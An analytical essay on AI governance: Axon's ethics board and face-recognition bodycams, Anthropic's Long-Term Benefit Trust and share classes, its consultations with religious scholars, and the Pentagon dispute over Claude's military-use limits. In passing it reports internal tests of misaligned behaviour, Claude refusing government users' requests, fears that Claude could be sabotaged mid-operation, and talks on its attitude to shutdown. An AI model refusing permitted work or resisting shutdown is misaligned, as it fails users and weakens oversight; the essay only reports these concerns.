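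The law professor Barry Friedman, a former chair of the ethics board, criticised the trial in an Associated Press story published by the Daily Herald as *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. He thought Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert scrutiny, and that neither police forces nor their suppliers should make such a decision alone. The board had set these conditions in 2019, and Axon would have met only one of them even if the software had since become accurate enough.

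Smith answered in a blog post that the trial was early field research, not a product launch, and would show which safeguards were needed. Ann-Li Cooke, Axon's director of responsible AI, told reporters that the company wanted the trial "focused strictly on serious offenders". Smith's answer doesn't address Friedman's objection, which was about who should authorise the experiment. He does have a point about research, because nobody can find out how well a camera recognises faces on a dark winter street without trying it there. The trial also had some outside review, since the Edmonton police submitted a privacy assessment to Alberta's privacy commissioner.

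The results known in 2026 are mostly about equipment. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that Axon used Corsight's software and that a "critical fault" stopped the matching for a week. The police asked for three more weeks in January to make up for it. In April Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, called the programme probably the riskiest use of algorithmic surveillance she had seen in Canada (Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026)). Reports that month still described the programme as a trial.

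Axon's rival Motorola Solutions told reporters that it could also turn on face recognition in its cameras but had chosen not to use it to identify people proactively, at least for now. By late 2025 Axon, which had once followed its ethics board's advice, was less cautious on this point than its competitor. The 2019 advice delayed Axon's return to face recognition by six years at most, and some of that delay was probably due to the technology.

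### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic went further and let outsiders elect some of its directors. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company, which holds a special class of stock that elects directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the number of those directors would grow over time. The Information reported that the Trust at one stage chose one director out of five. By 2026 it was entitled to choose four out of seven.

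Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to explain in its prospectus who would control the company. The table draws on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class of stock | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote |
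| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which also elects the directors the Trust does not choose |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, and has no general vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote |

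The arrangement protects the company's mission from investors very well, because someone who bought every Class A share still could not choose a single director. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days. The Trust's share does not expire, so the Trust should become more powerful as the founders leave.

The Trust offers much less protection from the founders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The Trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could advise against it and appeal to the directors they had elected, but those directors wouldn't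 have to agree. The trustees could replace them, but the company could release the model before new directors were found. The company may not even have to put a release to the board. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit requirement to do so.

OpenAI has a clearer rule. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, a safety committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. This is the most obvious power that Anthropic's trustees lack. However, many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the business they are supposed to control.

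So far the Trust is publicly known to have used its power only to appoint directors. They include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, whom it appointed in April 2026. There is no public record of the Trust removing a director or of its directors blocking a decision. It has also been slow to fill a vacancy. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong. For at least four months, the Trust therefore lacked the board majority it was entitled to, with three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders. One of the shareholders' choices, the chief executive Dario Amodei, could break a tie under the rules of the time.

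The trustees' independence is also open to question. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped lead Governor Newsom's expert group on AI, left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests he did anything improper as a trustee, but a trustee who might later want a job at the company has a financial interest in staying on good terms with it, even if he owns no stock in it. The four trustees in October were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. None specializes in AI safety, the first kind of expertise that Anthropic lists for the Trust. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

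Anthropic had not published the trust agreement by early October, so outsiders could not tell who could amend it or dissolve the Trust. A Wall Street Journal report, published in translation by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described the Trust as able to block important decisions under undisclosed terms.

### What it costs to ignore advisers

The three companies' advisers had four ways of putting pressure on executives, and each made it costly to ignore them in a different way.

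| Power | Example | Cost to a company that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Axon's board votes against the drone pilot | None, as long as outsiders don't hear of it |
| Publication | Axon's board reports on face recognition | Embarrassment, and a text that critics and legislators can quote |
| Resignation | Nine members leave Axon's board | A scandal, and the loss of the board's good name |
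| Votes | Anthropic's Trust elects directors | Executives can lose the decision, or their jobs |

Publishing an ethics board's findings matters most when someone outside the company has power over it. Axon sells to police forces, which answer to city councils, and a councillor who has read the board's report can ask why the city is buying a product that Axon's own advisers rejected. Google's council would have had less influence through publication, because Google planned to publish only a summary and few of its customers answer to voters.

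Ethics board members may restrain a company for years by threatening to resign, but once they do resign, they lose that influence and the company loses its best-informed internal critics. When Axon returned to face recognition in 2025, Friedman, a law professor who had resigned from its board, could still talk to reporters but could no longer question the engineers or vote on the plan.

OpenAI's directors had the votes to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, and did so, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute over safety, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if directors stopped a dangerous model. It does show that the legal right to dismiss a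 chief executive is of little use if the staff will leave with him. Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty, as well as public shareholders concerned about the stock price.

### The case for boards that only advise

A company has reasons to be more open with ethics advisers who can't stop it, even if power makes advisers harder to ignore. Engineers can show these advisers an unfinished product and admit their worries about it. If the advisers could veto the product or quote the engineers in public, lawyers would prepare the presentation instead. Axon's board heard about the police drone early enough to propose controls for a pilot that it opposed, an opportunity that city councils and journalists didn't have.

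Advisers without votes can also be more candid than directors, who have legal duties to the company and share responsibility for its decisions. An adviser can call a product indefensible without being responsible for what the company does about it. A purely advisory board can include people who disagree deeply, since it doesn't have to reach a common position.

Fortune (2026) summarises another argument against giving a mission's guardians too much power, made by the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author. They call the danger that such guardians will harm investors and also defeat their own aims the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop sales in the Israeli-occupied territories.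 Unilever responded by selling the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling the ice cream there. An AI trust might fail in a similar way if it blocked a model and the engineers left to build it for a less careful company. This risk is a reason to think hard before using a veto, but hardly a reason to have none, since a company has little need to listen to a trust that can't block its decisions.

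Purely advisory boards are weak because the company controls almost everything about them. It chooses the questions, decides what members may see, and can use their names for ethics washing while ignoring their advice. It can also withdraw their access most easily when that access matters most. Smith consulted Axon's board about a limited police drone, but in his hurry after the Uvalde school shooting, he announced the plan for drones in schools without its review.

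A right to advance notice would help with that last problem without giving advisers a veto. The company would have to tell the board about certain plans before acting on them, so members could object, publish or resign while the company could still change course. Anthropic's Trust already has such a right for a few decisions, including any transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

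## AI companies' consultations with religious scholars

The religious scholars whom Anthropic began consulting in the autumn of 2025 can only give advice, unlike the company's trustees, who can replace directors. Most of their advice is about how Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, should behave. In January 2026, the company published a 29,000-word document describing the behaviour it wants. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that it "directly shapes Claude's behavior" through training.

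Two Catholic clergymen reviewed Anthropic's constitution for Claude before publication. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed their names among the fifteen outside reviewers thanked. Brendan McGuire is a parish priest in Silicon Valley with a degree in computer science, and Paul Tighe is a bishop who helps run the Vatican's department for culture and education.

### The meetings

In late March 2026, about 15 Christians from churches, universities and business spent two days at Anthropic's headquarters. Four of them described the event for The Washington Post's *Can a chatbot have a soul?* (2026). The group discussed how Claude should answer people who are grieving or at risk of harming themselves, what attitude it should take to being shut down, and whether it could be called a "child of God". One participant said the group spent most of the time talking with the interpretability team,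 which studies what happens inside the models. Some staff did not want to rule out that they were making a creature to whom they owed moral duties, while others found that idea unhelpful.

Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, said that a year earlier she would not have called Anthropic a company that cares about religious ethics. She found its interest in religion more rigorous than that of other technology companies she had talked to. In ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026), she compared the company to a good college campus and praised the meetings as "pretty nerdy". Staff explained their models in plain language, then the visitors responded. The questions ranged from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should learn to read with a chatbot.

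Brian Patrick Green, who teaches AI ethics at Santa Clara University, was also impressed, but he said in Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* that some sessions were awkward. Everyone at his meeting wanted to listen, he said, yet there was "a question of what do we do with this information".

A second meeting, in late April, included Jews, Hindus, Sikhs, Mormons and Greek Orthodox Christians. By May, according to Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, the company had talked to people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which it did not list. *Anthropic consults Hindu monk to discuss AI ethics* (Ramesh, 2026) reported in October that the company had also consulted Swami Sarvapriyananda. Many of the conversations took place under nondisclosure agreements, although several participants have since spoken to reporters by name.

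Representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon have also met Vatican officials, and Microsoft has continued its religious outreach since signing the Rome Call.

### Olah at the Vatican

The Vatican invited Anthropic to the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas* on 25 May because the company seemed to be putting ethics first. Cardinal Michael Czerny asked the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who declined. Christopher Olah, the co-founder who leads the company's interpretability research, went instead.

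Olah began with an admission. Every frontier laboratory, including his own, works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing: it has to make money, stay at the front of the research, and cope with rivalry between countries and with its own people's pride. Good intentions don't remove these pressures, he said, so the world needs "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". He then named three questions on which he wanted the Church's help:

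1. How can poor countries share in the gains from AI, if it displaces workers on a very large scale and a few rich countries control its development?
2. What would it mean for people and families to flourish when AI models are everywhere?
3. What kind of thing is an AI model?

The admission supports Leo's argument for regulation, because a company that can't fully trust its own judgement needs someone else to check it. But Olah did not ask for regulation. In his speech (Olah (2026), *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*), he asked churches, scholars and governments to pay attention, criticise the laboratories and "push events in a better direction". Futurism's *Eating and Having Cake* nevertheless reported that he wanted them to set rules. Leo did ask for strong laws and independent oversight in the encyclical Olah was there to launch,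 as The Decoder noted.

On 29 September *The New York Times* reported that Olah had read an advance copy of *Magnifica Humanitas* and was so alarmed by its passage denying AI consciousness that he suggested pulling out of the launch, according to Catholic Culture's *Anthropic cofounder made case to Vatican that AI could be conscious*. He went anyway because he felt a responsibility to voice his concerns, according to The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026). At the Vatican, he and his team privately urged the Pope's advisers to take the possibility of AI consciousness seriously.

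The Catholic writer Christopher Hale (2026), in *NYT*, a post about the report, treats this as an attempt to edit the Pope's teaching. That is unlikely, because Leo had signed the encyclical on 15 May and the text was almost certainly final before Olah's team arrived. The team could still hope to influence what the Church would teach next.

Olah made much the same case publicly, in front of the Pope. He said his team had found that the models contain structures that mirror results from neuroscience, show evidence of introspection, and have internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He said that he did not know what this meant but that it deserved further thought.

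A state that functionally mirrors fear affects a model's behaviour roughly as fear affects a person's, but it need not feel like anything. Models learn from a lot of writing by and about frightened people, so one would expect them to develop such states whether or not they are conscious. Olah's findings therefore don't refute the encyclical, but they make its flat denial look overconfident, because there is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine and his request for more thought was modest.

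It is hard to say whether Anthropic would profit if the Church agreed with him. A chatbot that might be conscious sounds more impressive than one that isn't, and Anthropic would appear to be protecting it as well as selling it. But if people came to believe that Claude could suffer, they might object to its working day and night for no pay, and Anthropic's business depends on that work.

### Who was influencing whom

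Anthropic described the consultations as a way to learn from religious traditions. The *Times* report, as Hale summarises it, describes a campaign to raise with religious scholars the possibility that Claude "might be conscious or have moral status". Both descriptions can be true of the same meeting. Anthropic had said openly that it also wanted to share what it knew about the technology, and visitors who learn about a model from the people who build it tend to adopt the builders' view of it.

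In April an Anthropic executive took a group of religious thinkers to dinner at an expensive restaurant in San Francisco, and they went home with a handwritten note, a coffee mug and a bound copy of the constitution. The theologian David Decosimo complained that the company was "wining & dining them to the max". The invitation itself is worth more than the dinner and gifts, which are unlikely to change anyone's theology. Few scholars of religion get to advise the makers of a product that millions of people use, and a harsh critic might not expect to be invited again.

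Some of the people Anthropic consulted have become its allies. Green, who had reviewed the constitution, joined other Catholic scholars in filing a federal court brief supporting the company in its lawsuit against the US government, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *The Priest Inside Anthropic’s A.I*. The lawsuit arose partly from Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude in autonomous weapons. The scholars had their own reasons to support the company, because the Holy See had opposed such weapons since 2014, long before Anthropic began consulting theologians.

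The lobbying at the Vatican has had no visible effect on Pope Leo. In his speech of 30 October, he repeated that machines are tools and should not have rights.

### What the advice changed

Anthropic hoped that the conversations might inform the constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the behaviour it tests for. It has published one clear example of an idea that came out of them. In a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, the group kept returning to the role of a mentor, whom a person can turn to when under pressure to act against their values. Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use the tool just before actions with serious consequences, often noting that it had a conflict of interest. On several internal tests, misaligned behaviour was markedly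 less common when the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process.

The company says it doesn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause. A simple test would be to give Claude a second version of the tool that returns a neutral sentence, such as one about the weather. If misbehaviour fell as much with that version, the moral content would have contributed nothing. The idea owes more to psychology than to religion, although Christians and Buddhists have long had spiritual directors and teachers who act as mentors.

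Changes to the constitution itself are harder to trace. An earlier version leaked before Anthropic published the document, so outsiders can compare the two texts, but they can't tell whether a given change came from a bishop, another reviewer or Anthropic's own staff.

A critique by the rabbi Mois Navon is a better test because he published it. Anthropic had asked him for feedback, and in *Claude's Constitution* (Navon, 2026) he went through the January text almost line by line. The table gives four of his proposals.

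| January 2026 text | Navon's proposal |
|---|---|
| Claude should care "about the world" | "About humanity", because human flourishing takes priority over animals and the environment |
| A person "can have" good values and be very good at a job | "Should have", if the passage is meant as an instruction |
| Claude should avoid actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive" | "Unethical actions especially those that are unsafe or deceptive", since the other two are kinds of unethical action |
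| Anthropic will be open about behaviour that departs from its intentions | Grade these failures from "annoying" to "lethal", and contain the lethal ones |

If these proposals appear in later editions, some would be better evidence of influence than others. A careful copy-editor might change "can have" to "should have" anyway, but hardly anyone at a San Francisco technology company would narrow Claude's concern from the world to humanity unless someone like Navon had argued for it.

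Navon also recommended treating Claude as "psychologically sensitive yet non-sentient". If Anthropic expressed more doubt about Claude's possible consciousness in the next edition of the constitution, that would show that a religious adviser could change the company's mind on a question that matters to Olah, one of the constitution's authors.

### A model's values and a company's obligations

Even if Anthropic accepted every proposal, the advisers would have changed how Claude behaves without placing any obligation on the company. If a priest's advice on comforting grieving users made Claude more honest with them, those users would benefit, but the advice would not affect whether Anthropic tests its next model properly, lets auditors in, or delays a release when a test goes badly. A law could require all three regardless of how the company's chatbot treats users.

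The word "constitution" makes Anthropic's control over the document easier to miss. A country's constitution restrains the government, which usually can't amend it alone, but Anthropic writes Claude's constitution, decides what it means and can replace it whenever it likes. Navon quotes Thomas Hobbes's remark that covenants without the sword are merely words, and asks what sword will restrain Claude. Training restrains Claude, though imperfectly. The constitution provides no comparable restraint on Anthropic, so Leo's warning about a morality set by a few applies even to a company that consults widely.

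*Claude's AI Constitution Series*, by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, recommends tying the undefined ethical terms in Claude's constitution to human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This would move part of the choice of values outside the company, since Anthropic could not rewrite those texts and anyone could compare its definitions with them. However, human rights law gives little guidance on many of the questions a chatbot gets, such as whether to tell a child that her dead dog is in heaven. Adopting the proposal would also still be voluntary.

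### Is religion a set of principles?

The anthropologist Webb Keane, of the University of Michigan, thinks companies misunderstand what they are asking for. If they assume that every religion contains moral principles they can extract and give to a model, they will favour the traditions that look most like "a rule book". Those are mainly the scriptural religions, in practice Judaism, Christianity and Islam. The companies will also distort traditions whose followers don't see them mainly as systems of ethics, and leave out the ritual, doctrine and relationships through which most believers live their faith.

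Inviting more traditions does not answer this objection, because companies can ask a Hindu monk for extractable principles just as they can ask a priest. Anthropic's better answer is that it does not want Claude to adopt any tradition's worldview and is interested in how good character forms, which is a question about practice. Green likewise understood the aim as giving Claude a disposition to behave well, because no one can write a rule for every case.

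Navon supports Keane by arguing that rules alone can't make anyone moral, and that the Bible itself rejects the idea of a complete code, since it also commands people to "do the right and the good". So even Judaism, a religion known for its laws, is more than a set of rules. But Navon also weakens Keane's case, because he drew dozens of specific recommendations from Jewish texts, and an engineer could use many of them without knowing Hebrew.

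*The New York Times* reported that Olah was interested in whether imitating the Catholic sacrament of confession could affect how a model understands itself. A model can report its own mistakes, and it might behave better for doing so. For a Catholic, though, confession also requires sorrow for the sin and a priest who absolves it in God's name, and extracting only the self-report leaves these out. Keane's criticism is decisive against a company that claims to have put religion into its model, but has much less force against one that claims to have borrowed a useful technique.

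### Averaging two traditions

In 2025 Sam Altman said that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". Averaging works reasonably well for questions of degree, such as how blunt to be when asked for an opinion of someone's novel, but it fails when traditions give opposite answers.

A family might ask a chatbot whether doctors may switch off the ventilator keeping a dying grandmother alive. Catholic teaching lets doctors stop a treatment whose burdens are out of proportion to its benefits. Many Orthodox rabbis would let doctors decide not to start the ventilator, but forbid them to switch it off once it is running, because that act shortens her life. Scoring "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and weighting the Catholic view at 60% and the Orthodox view at 40%, gives an average of 0.6, which does not answer the family's question.

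The chatbot could follow the view with more weight, but then it would tell every family "yes", and the Orthodox view would have no more influence at 40% than at 1%. It could instead answer at random, telling six families in ten "yes" and four "no", but neither tradition thinks a woman's death should depend on chance.

Someone also has to choose how much weight each tradition gets. Counting every person equally would give Judaism about 0.2% of the weight, its share of the world's population, so its position would never prevail in a disagreement with a larger faith. If traditions are weighted equally instead, the result depends on whether Protestantism is counted as one tradition or several hundred.

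A 2005 Israeli law addressed this disagreement. It forbids doctors to switch off a running ventilator but lets them fit one with a timer so that it runs in cycles. When a cycle ends, doctors may decide not to start another, which counts as not beginning a treatment. Lawmakers found this solution by taking seriously the rabbis' distinction between stopping a treatment and not beginning one, and no choice of weights would have led to it.

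Altman's phrase was offhand, and he could reply that any alternative would mean relying on his company's own morality. A chatbot giving advice can easily avoid imposing one morality by asking a family what they believe and explaining what their tradition teaches. Anthropic's stated aim, that Claude should draw on religious and secular views "with equal depth and rigor", suits such conversations. It helps less when a model acts for people who disagree, as when an AI agent that runs a hospital's schedule must either book a disputed procedure or not.

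The traditions also disagree about why anyone should obey a rule. Anthropic prefers to explain its rules to Claude because it thinks models generalise better from rules they understand. Navon warns that people who understand the reason for a rule can also find a reason to break it, as King Solomon did, and says Jews follow the commandments because God commands them.

### The charge of reputation-building

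Futurism accused Anthropic of going to extreme lengths to present itself as the industry's ethical choice, and Gizmodo called its work on the welfare of AI systems "part moral soul-searching, part marketing". The company had reasons to want a good reputation. It was in dispute with the Pentagon and was trying to raise $30 billion at the time of the Vatican launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered by AI labs alone*. About a week after the launch, it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) put the company's value at $965 billion and Olah's wealth at just under $8 billion, so he has a large personal stake in the incentives he described to the Pope.

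Some of the Christians at the March meeting had wondered whether Anthropic was looking for political allies. All four who spoke to The Washington Post left believing that it sincerely wanted their advice. Green adds that religious thinkers would soon notice if the company were pretending, and that the backlash would be hard to recover from. But the visitors mostly met researchers, who may well be sincere while their employer benefits from the publicity. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz doubts that it is worth trying to establish whether executives are sincere, and would rather judge their actions and the incentives in their business model. She also worries that religious language around AI makes people harder to reason with and gives leaders more power over their followers.

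The term "ethics washing" does not fit this case, because Anthropic has supported binding rules, including SB 53. The dispute over consciousness is also evidence that the company wanted more than publicity. It considered missing the Pope's event because of one passage in the encyclical, and its representative contradicted that passage on stage.

The secrecy is harder to defend. Priests and rabbis may speak more freely in private, and Anthropic may have shown them unpublished research, but it could still publish a summary of the advice it received, including what it rejected and why. So far the public knows about one experiment that worked, but very little about what the scholars asked for and didn't get.

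## Limits that Google and Anthropic set on military use

Google and Anthropic have each turned down military work that the law allowed. After thousands of its employees protested, Google promised in 2018 not to build AI weapons, but it withdrew the promise less than seven years later. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on how the Pentagon could use Claude, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company.

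### Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to use AI to pick out vehicles and people in drone video, because its analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Google supplied some of the software. Gizmodo revealed the company's role in March 2018, and employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and to promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About 4,000 people eventually signed, roughly 5% of the staff, and about a dozen resigned.

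Google said that its software only flagged images for a human to review. The employees replied that once the military had the software, it could easily use it to help with strikes. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. She had put its value at $9 million. The Intercept published internal emails with higher estimates of $15 million at first and eventually $250 million a year.

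A week later Pichai published Google's AI Principles, which included four kinds of AI that the company would not build:

1. Technologies likely to cause overall harm.
2. Weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help to injure them.
3. Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.
4. Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

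Pichai added that Google would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. The second item was also less restrictive than the employees had wanted. Injuring people is arguably not the main purpose of software that finds trucks in a video, so Google might have been able to defend Maven under the new rules.

The principles influenced at least one decision. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit them. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might have lost anyway.

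### Why Google dropped the pledge

Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should win. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that "supports national security". In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but does not name anything it will refuse to build.

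The post gives a reason to work with democratic armies, but it doesn't explain why Google also had to drop its promise about surveillance. A democracy should have little need for surveillance that violates international norms. Google can say that its general commitment to human rights still rules out such surveillance. But outsiders can't easily show that a company has broken a general commitment, as they could with a ban on weapons.

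Google's pledge had lasted mainly because employees wanted it and it cost the company little. Engineers who understood AI were scarce in 2018, and rivals would have hired those who left. The Maven contract was worth $9 million, less than a hundredth of one percent of Google's annual revenue.

By 2025 Google's employees had lost much of their influence. Google had cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. That year nearly 200 people at its AI laboratory signed a letter against military contracts, with no visible effect. Military AI had also become a valuable market. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024, and by the end of that year Meta and Anthropic were offering models to American defence agencies. Keeping its promise would have meant Google giving up business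 to competitors, and no outside body could enforce the promise.

Maven continued without Google. The data company Palantir took a leading role, and the project grew from a tool for labelling video into a system that helps commanders choose targets. By 2026 that system reportedly ran on Claude.

### The two uses Anthropic excluded

Anthropic accepted military work within limits. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the company's policy for them allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The policy always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In July 2025, with those exclusions in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

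That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, required such a clause in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions.

Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose and attack targets on its own. A better model might remove that objection. The company objected to mass surveillance because existing law did not account for what AI could do. For example, federal agencies can buy location data on Americans from commercial brokers without a warrant. No team of analysts could use such data to follow millions of people, but an AI model might, and a better model would make the problem worse.

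Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, and that it did not want autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If both sides meant what they said, they were disputing who would decide whether to allow these uses if the Pentagon changed its mind. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and a defence secretary can rewrite the Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

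Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, gave a practical reason for refusing. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either rule. That would be impractical for missile defence. The court treated the same conversation as an offer of flexibility, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military operations.

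### The blacklisting

The negotiations had been polite, and they collapsed within a week.

1. On 24 February Hegseth told Dario Amodei to accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on the 27th. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.
2. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.
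3. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then accused the company of "a master class in arrogance" and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. The Pentagon gave itself six months to phase Claude out.
4. On 3 March Hegseth made the formal designation under two separate statutes.
5. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

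Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the other that it was essential. His ban on contractors was also wider than the law allowed. The government later conceded in court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

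### Two courts, two answers

The dispute went to different courts under the two statutes. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
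|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply-chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the law guards against | Sabotage, or otherwise "subverting" a system | Sabotage, or otherwise "manipulating" a system |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, because it had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, because it got prompt notice and could respond afterwards |

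The wording of the statutes explains part of the disagreement. An American company with a top-secret security clearance is hard to call an "adversary", but it is certainly a "person", so the Washington case depended on the word "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took it to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive. He held that the law concerned "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

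Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. Under the majority's reading, she pointed out, any supplier able and willing to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable becomes a risk, even if it wrote the restriction into the contract. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, agrees with her. Its members have an interest in the outcome, but the argument is strong regardless. For example, a mapping company whose software blocks copying would be "denying" a function in the majority's sense. The Pentagon would still have to show that excluding the company was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would do, so not every software licence is in danger. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that the majority relied on a dictionary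 even though Congress's records point to a different kind of threat.

The courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from the same timeline. Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and had still won a Pentagon contract, and that the Pentagon acted only after the company rejected a contract term, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Lin noted that the restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude, and that the government acted the day after Amodei publicly criticised its position. Both are right about the dates, because Amodei both rejected the term and criticised the government's position in his statement of 26 February.

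Katsas better explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" was new, and a customer who insists on a term will normally leave a supplier who rejects it. That does not explain why the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs had to stop using Claude too, or why Hegseth told contractors to cut all ties. Lin was considering those wider measures, while the appeals court was reviewing only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. She could also cite Michael's four-page memorandum justifying the designation, which said the risk had grown because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", although talking to newspapers doesn't make a company's software more dangerous.

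### Could Anthropic have sabotaged Claude?

Michael warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the evidence in California showed that it couldn't. Once the Pentagon has a copy of a model, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. The ban on the two uses was only a contractual promise, which the company had no technical means of enforcing.

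The government then argued that Anthropic could secretly train its moral views into the next model before delivery. This argument is stronger because Anthropic openly trains Claude to follow a constitution. The D.C. Circuit also noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin's order describes one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, as a mix-up in which the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

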